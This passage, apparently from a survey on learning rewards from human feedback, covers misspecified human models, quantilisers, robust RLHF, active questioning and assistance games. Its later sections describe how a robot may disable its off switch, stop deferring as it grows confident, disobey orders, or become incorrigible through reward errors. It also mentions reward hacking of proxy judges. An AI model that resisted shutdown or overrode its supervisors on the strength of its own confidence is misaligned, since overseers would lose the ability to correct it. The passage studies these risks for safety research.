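Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a small error in the discount factor causes only a small divergence. The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including these extravagant ones, while Hong and colleagues assume that the feedback identifies one reward from a limited family. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold for a restricted set of rewards. However, Hong and colleagues' bound is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it allows a divergence of 500, whereas a model that predicted random behaviour would have a divergence of at most 1.6. Whether a slightly wrong discount factor does harm therefore depends mostly on how well the designers have limited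 the candidate rewards.

### Options the person never considered

A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If it knew she had noticed only one packet, it would infer nothing about which of the two she prefers.

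In the worst case, a robot infers the opposite of what the person intends. Suppose the person can show the robot only two routes, one crossing four cells of lava and the other five, and picks the first. The robot initially considers rewards of −1 and +1 per lava cell equally likely, and β is 1.

| Routes the robot thinks were available (cells of lava) | Probability that the person dislikes lava |
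|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (correct) | 73% |
| 2 and 4 | 12% |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 31% |

In the second row, the robot wrongly assumes that the person could have shown a better route, and it overlooks the worse route that they rejected. The person's choice then looks like the worst available, so the robot infers that they probably like lava.

Freedman and colleagues simulated robots with mistaken beliefs about a person's options, using four grid worlds and randomly chosen sets of routes. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the real options. As long as the person could show the best route, mistakes about the other routes made almost no difference on average. When the robot wrongly believed the person could show the best route, average regret was 0.23 if the robot's list included all the person's real options, and 2.06 if it left some out. In the worst case it was 24.7.

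They suggest erring towards a longer list of options, which also reduces the damage in the table above. But a longer list would not have helped with the peanuts, because the robot's mistake was to include a packet the shopper hadn't seen. Random sets of routes are also a poor guide to what real people overlook. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, a natural reading of the word "goal", and this alone produced a regret of 0.67.

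### Biases that reveal what people want

A person who sometimes makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. Someone who always picks the better of two answers reveals only which is better. Under the Boltzmann model, a person picks the worse answer more often when the two are close in value, so the frequency of their mistakes also shows how much better one answer is.

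In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that other biases can help in the same way. They simulated people with several biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, and gave the system the correct model of each. In small random environments, with enough data, the system learned more from a biased person than from a rational one when the bias had the right strength. This was true of every bias except one modelled on loss aversion.

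They also simulated a driver with one of four levels of concern for speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars at every level, so the system learned almost nothing about its reward. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it left the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed. Seeing whether the driver merged or left the road gave the system about half the information it needed to identify the reward.

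Ignoring a bias made the system's conclusions much worse. When it used the Boltzmann model for people with other biases, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon, and the system concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more to them. The system often did better than with the Boltzmann model if it knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength. It also did better if it recognised that a person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

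These findings are consistent with the more optimistic results of Hong and colleagues, whose bound also allows large errors in the reward when the model is very inaccurate. The study by Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, so it shows what a strong bias would do but doesn't measure how strong real people's biases are.

### Learning biases from data

If guessing the bias is risky, a system could try to learn it. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then looked for the reward that would make this planner produce the observed behaviour. This required normative assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and tried two further assumptions in separate versions. In one, the system was given the reward for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, it was given none, but started with a planner trained to act optimally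 and adjusted it.

They tested both on simulated demonstrators in grid worlds. Six demonstrators either acted optimally or had a bias such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and six more had the same planners with random errors added. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over each group:

| Model of the demonstrator | No random errors | Random errors |
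|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal, exact planner | 96% | 48% |
| Assumed optimal, neural planner | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed Boltzmann, neural planner | 75% | 85% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, with no rewards known | 87% | 86% |

When the system knew no rewards, it earned an average of 86.4% of the maximum if it started from an optimal planner and 2.6% if it didn't. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore occurs in practice as well as in theory, but a rough assumption of competence overcame most of it.

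Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the overall results because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the demonstrators' biases. That was true when demonstrators made no random errors, and the exact planner then did best despite ignoring their biases. When demonstrators made random errors, the exact planner earned about half as much reward as the learned planners. Real people make random errors, which favours learning, but their biases probably also differ between tasks, which would undermine the assumption that they always plan in the same way.

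### When a crude model is better than none

Taking feedback literally also means assuming a feedback model in which people consider every option and choose the best. The evidence suggests that this model is seldom the safest default. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, it is the only standard model that tolerates no error. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, wrongly assuming random errors reduced the neural planner's result from 87% to 75%, while wrongly assuming no errors reduced it from 85% to 47%. If a developer knows nothing else about the people giving feedback, it is better to assume that they sometimes make mistakes.

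Correcting for a particular bias is riskier. Suppose raters' liking for flattery makes a reward model score flattering answers 0.4 too high. A developer who subtracts 0.1 leaves an error of 0.3, and one who subtracts 0.7 leaves an error of 0.3 in the other direction. Subtracting any amount greater than 0 and less than 0.8, twice the actual bias, is better than no correction, but a correction in the wrong direction always increases the error. The example fits Chan and colleagues' finding that knowing the type of bias often helps even when the estimate of its strength is wrong.

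The developer can't determine from the ratings alone which direction is right. This requires other evidence, such as questions with known answers, tasks where the person's aim is already clear, or what people say about their choices after seeing the results.

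## Acting on an uncertain objective

If a system with a posterior over true rewards maximises the average reward, it discards the uncertainty, as the lava example showed. But *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this holds only if the system can't learn more about the reward. Uncertainty affects what the system does only if it guards against being wrong, or can find out more by asking people or letting them decide.

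### Optimising less

The Lavaland robot guarded against error by planning for the worst case. A quantiliser, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, instead limits how hard it optimises. It samples actions from a source of ordinary behaviour, such as a language model before reinforcement learning, ranks them by proxy reward, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%.

No answer can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the starting model gives a disastrous answer once in a million responses, the quantiliser gives it at most once in 10,000, however high its score, while a maximiser might give it every time. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which answers the proxy overrates.

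Safety reduces performance somewhat. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, picking from the top 1% gives an expected true reward of 1.88, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000 answers. The guarantee also depends on how safe the starting behaviour is and how often the system acts. Over 10,000 choices, the expected number of disasters could still be as high as one. A brilliant plan that the starting model produces once in a billion tries also remains almost as rare.

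### Hedging against errors in the reward

Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons. Suppose three models score one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another answer 1, 3 and 5. The second answer has the higher average, but the first ranks higher if we judge each by its lowest score, or by its average minus half the variance (about 2.0 against 1.7). Disagreement between the models can reveal random errors and unfamiliar answers, but not a mistake they all share, such as scoring flattery too highly because the same raters favored it.

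Wang and colleagues' May 2026 paper on distributionally robust RLHF compares methods that need only one reward model. These methods assume that the model's scores for a prompt may be wrong by up to some total amount. The standard method maximises the worst-case reward, while the paper's own method minimises the worst-case regret.

Suppose answers A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the errors add up to at most 2 points:

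| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A 75% of the time, B 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| A 50% of the time, B 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The standard method picks the even split, which loses least if one answer turns out worse than expected. But if A is really worth 5, the even split earns 3.5, while always choosing A would earn 5. The regret method picks the 75–25 split, which never earns more than 0.75 less than the best possible choice. The regret method moves towards always choosing A as the allowed error shrinks towards zero, and towards an even split as the allowed error grows.

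Wang and colleagues prove that their method earns at least as much true reward as the standard one if the proxy ranks the answers correctly but gets their scores wrong. This guarantee is less useful than it sounds, because maximising the proxy would do at least as well as either method when the ranking is correct.

The earlier experiments, in which the regret method did best, are better evidence for it. Two ensembles in the same comparison peaked at 0.94 and 1.00, below the 1.20 of ordinary PPO, so not every form of hedging helped. The test used a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and a second reward model in place of the true reward. A stronger reward model also helped to tune the new method's settings. The results compare each method at its peak, which a developer without access to the true reward could not identify.

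In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a way to find that moment for software that picks the highest-scoring of n answers. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. For example, suppose an answer that outscores a share u of answers on the proxy has a true reward of u − u¹⁰⁰. True reward then rises with the proxy score up to about the 95th percentile and falls sharply above it.

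| Number of answers (n) | Average true reward of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and calculates where the curve peaks, here at n = 10. It can also tune a softer rule that favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. In one test, the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Once n reached about 50, the tuned soft rule produced about 10% more true reward than taking the best of n. With proxies learned from noisy labels, tuning found the peak when there was one. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was to ignore it.

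HedgeTune's guarantee requires the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute for routine use. That would protect against differences between the proxy and the source of those scores, but not against differences between that source and what people want. Early stopping and the χ² penalty similarly depend on outside estimates.

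### Asking

*Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user, Alice, adjusting the reward for her flight-booking software. She wants a cheap flight, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She stops adjusting when the software picks the right flight in training, a $7 non-stop, and doesn't notice that she never penalised overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design learns that the $7 flight was the best available, but very little about how she would rank the others.

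The active method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions. One would lead the software to book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but she chooses the second function, which shows that she minds flying overnight.

The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known

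Suppose two questions each have two equally likely answers, so the uncertainty about either answer is 1 bit. If Alice would answer the first at random whatever her true reward, the information gained about that reward is 0. If her answer to the second would match her true reward 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer would remain even if her reward were known, so the gain is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits.

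Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on choosing flights and navigating a grid of hot and cold objects. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen questions with few options led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing questions by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random. Asking users to set the weight of one feature while the others stayed fixed also worked well, even when the true reward included interactions between features that no question could express.

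However, the simulated users made errors exactly as the method assumed, and real people may not. The questions also concerned only the training environment, so this method could not have asked Alice about lava. Finally, information gain doesn't measure whether an answer would change what the system does, so a question can be informative without being useful.

Language models face the same choice between guessing and asking. Suppose 60% of people who ask how to reset their device mean a phone and 40% mean a router. Phone instructions would satisfy 60% of them immediately, while asking which device they mean could satisfy nearly everyone one message later. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF discourages such questions because it trains models to produce single responses that raters like.

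Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi addressed this in 2024 by simulating the next exchange and labelling each response by how the conversation turned out, much as the hindsight method does for advice. Models trained this way became better at asking questions that revealed what the user meant. CollabLLM, a 2025 method, rewards responses for their expected effect on the rest of the conversation. The CollabLLM paper reported that people were more satisfied with the resulting model and spent less time on their tasks. Both methods use training to teach a model when to ask questions, without an explicit posterior over what the user wants.

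### Assistance games and the off switch

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, which depends on parameters that only the human can observe. The robot starts with a prior over these parameters and learns about them from what the human does. Because the robot's payoff is the true reward and not a rating, it gains nothing by fooling the human and may gain by asking or waiting.

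The off-switch game is a small example. A robot is considering an action and can take it, switch itself off, or propose it and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a faultless person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the action whenever it would be harmful.

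Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The benefit comes entirely from the information in the person's decision. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth between 0 and 2, so the robot would have no reason to wait.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e, which falls below the 2 from acting at once when e exceeds 0.4. This limit gets lower as the robot becomes more confident:

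| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate above which deferring is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer only if the person is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess. Sometimes we want the robot not to defer. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They use the Boltzmann model of human error, in which people seldom get important decisions wrong. With β = 1, a person would misjudge an action worth +10 or −10 only about once in 22,000 times. A constant error rate e is probably a better model of a supervisor who is tired or has been misled.

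Designers could keep a robot deferring to a person by making it less certain of her preferences than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. But some uncertainty is essential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, a robot that is certain of her preferences will disable its off switch.

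### When the system has learned enough

A robot that learns from people gradually loses its reason to defer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that receives a long series of orders and infers from them what the person wants. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it eventually follows only optimal orders. In the table above, the robot moves down the rows as it grows more confident, while the person's error rate stays the same.

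Disobeying an order benefits the person if the robot's model of her is right. If the model omits features she cares about, her sensible orders can look like mistakes to the robot. In simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that simply obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did little harm and made the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot too many features instead of too few.

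They also suggest a way to test whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys during a trial period and, after each order, looks for the reward that best explains that order alone. If the model is adequate, this reward should nearly always lead the robot to choose what the person ordered. If it often doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test improved results when features were missing and didn't harm them when none were.

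The "fully updated deference" objection concerns systems far more capable than these. Proponents of assistance games hope that a system will let people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. According to LessWrong's *updated deference* page, the system would do even better to learn its goal by observing people, after which it would have no reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour.

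How serious this is depends on whether the system's confidence can be misplaced. If it has learned the right reward, then overruling a mistaken person gives her what she wants. But if the true reward is not among its candidates, or its model of people is wrong, it may become equally confident in a wrong reward, and people will be unable to correct it when they most need to. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases where errors in the programmed reward function remove the system's incentive to follow shutdown commands. The earlier results on misspecification show how easily such errors can arise.

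The system might not defer even while it is still learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had another source of information, it could disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide whether to act.

Some replies offer other reasons for a system to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows exactly what its owner wants may still not know something she does, such as that the floor is wet. People's preferences also change, so the robot may have to keep learning. Both reasons weaken as a system becomes better informed than its supervisors and better at predicting them.

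Other replies make deference a requirement in its own right. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an AI system to a doctor who is sure that a patient should have an anaesthetic but must by law respect a refusal, even if it gives the doctor no new information. People will sometimes make bad decisions, however, and ARCHES warns that too much deference could lead to catastrophic errors.

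There are several proposals for building such a system. Carey recommends looking for designs in which shutdown depends on one small, verified component instead of on a correct prior and reward function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for modifying a goal so that a system pursuing it will accept updates to the goal, and proves that under certain conditions this doesn't reduce performance. The modified goal does not strictly discourage the system from blocking updates if doing so has no downside for the system, so developers would have to give tampering at least a slight downside. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. But if reward doesn't set a system's goal, as Turner argues, developers would still have to check what the system had learned.

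The objection is a convincing argument against relying on uncertainty alone to keep a system under control. But it doesn't justify building systems that are certain of their objectives, since such systems would have even less reason to defer.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

Solving an assistance game exactly takes a lot of computation, because the robot must plan for every belief it might come to hold. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their solutions, the human chose actions partly to teach the robot. Even so, studies before AssistanceZero had at most about 20 possible goals.

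Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in Minecraft, in which an assistant helps someone build a house but can't see the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Both players earn +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, learned to do almost nothing, because without knowing the plan it would usually place blocks wrongly.

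Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the person's plan from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses these predictions to choose actions.

The assistant needed a simulated person to train with, so the researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. One simulated person was trained only to earn reward and approximated the Boltzmann model. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and it was the worst of eight models at predicting people's actions. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation of real players with planning.

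They compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that predicts what a person would do next, as code-completion tools do, and with a version of it fine-tuned on recordings of an expert human assistant. The table shows the results with the simulated person, who finished about 90% of the house in every case:

| Assistant | Actions by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
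| None | 245 | none |
| Predicts the person's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants also placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections, so if it built the walls too high and the player removed one or two blocks, it removed the rest.

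These results show that a system can plan usefully with an enormous number of possible goals. They don't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because the researchers found RLHF hard to apply to the game and did not test it. The assistant also trained on the true reward, which was available because the software had a record of each plan, but nobody has such a record of what chatbot users want.

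For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating each message as an action and a written description of a task as the hidden goal. One language model would play a user with that task. Another, given the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to mislead the user, since the judge would still give a low score if the task was unfinished. For coding, hidden tests could replace the judge. But the judge and the tests would both be proxy rewards, whose errors the assistant could learn to exploit. The method would also depend on how well the simulated user resembled real users.

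### Theoretical results from July 2026

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The human has a preference that the assistant cannot see and that may change from round to round. Over many rounds, the human and assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned, minus a shortfall. Playing 10,000 times as many rounds divides the average shortfall per round by about 10, or by about 100 if the two have agreed on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

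These guarantees require the human to follow a particular learning algorithm too. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, which removes much of the difficulty of learning from people.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show that a robot can be impossible to correct if it assumes that people never act in order to be understood. A person and a robot are building one of two block shapes. At one point, the shape the person wants requires a block at the side, while the other could continue with a block at the side or on top. If the robot initially gives the right shape a probability b, then after the person places a block at the side, it gives it a probability of

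2b / (1 + b)

If b is 20%, this is only 33%, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top would also lead to the wrong shape, so the person can't prevent it.

A robot that expects people to choose actions to influence it would interpret the block at the side as a signal, much as inverse reward design interprets the designer's choice of reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which this reasoning reveals the goal in a single step, without computationally demanding planning. Such a robot could read too much into an action not meant as a signal, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it would still give people more control over the outcome because it responds more strongly to their actions.

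As of December 2026, no deployed system is publicly known to choose its actions by solving an assistance game. Some chatbots ask clarifying questions, and some coding agents request permission before risky steps, but developers can produce both behaviours through ordinary training or fixed rules, without a posterior over what the user wants.
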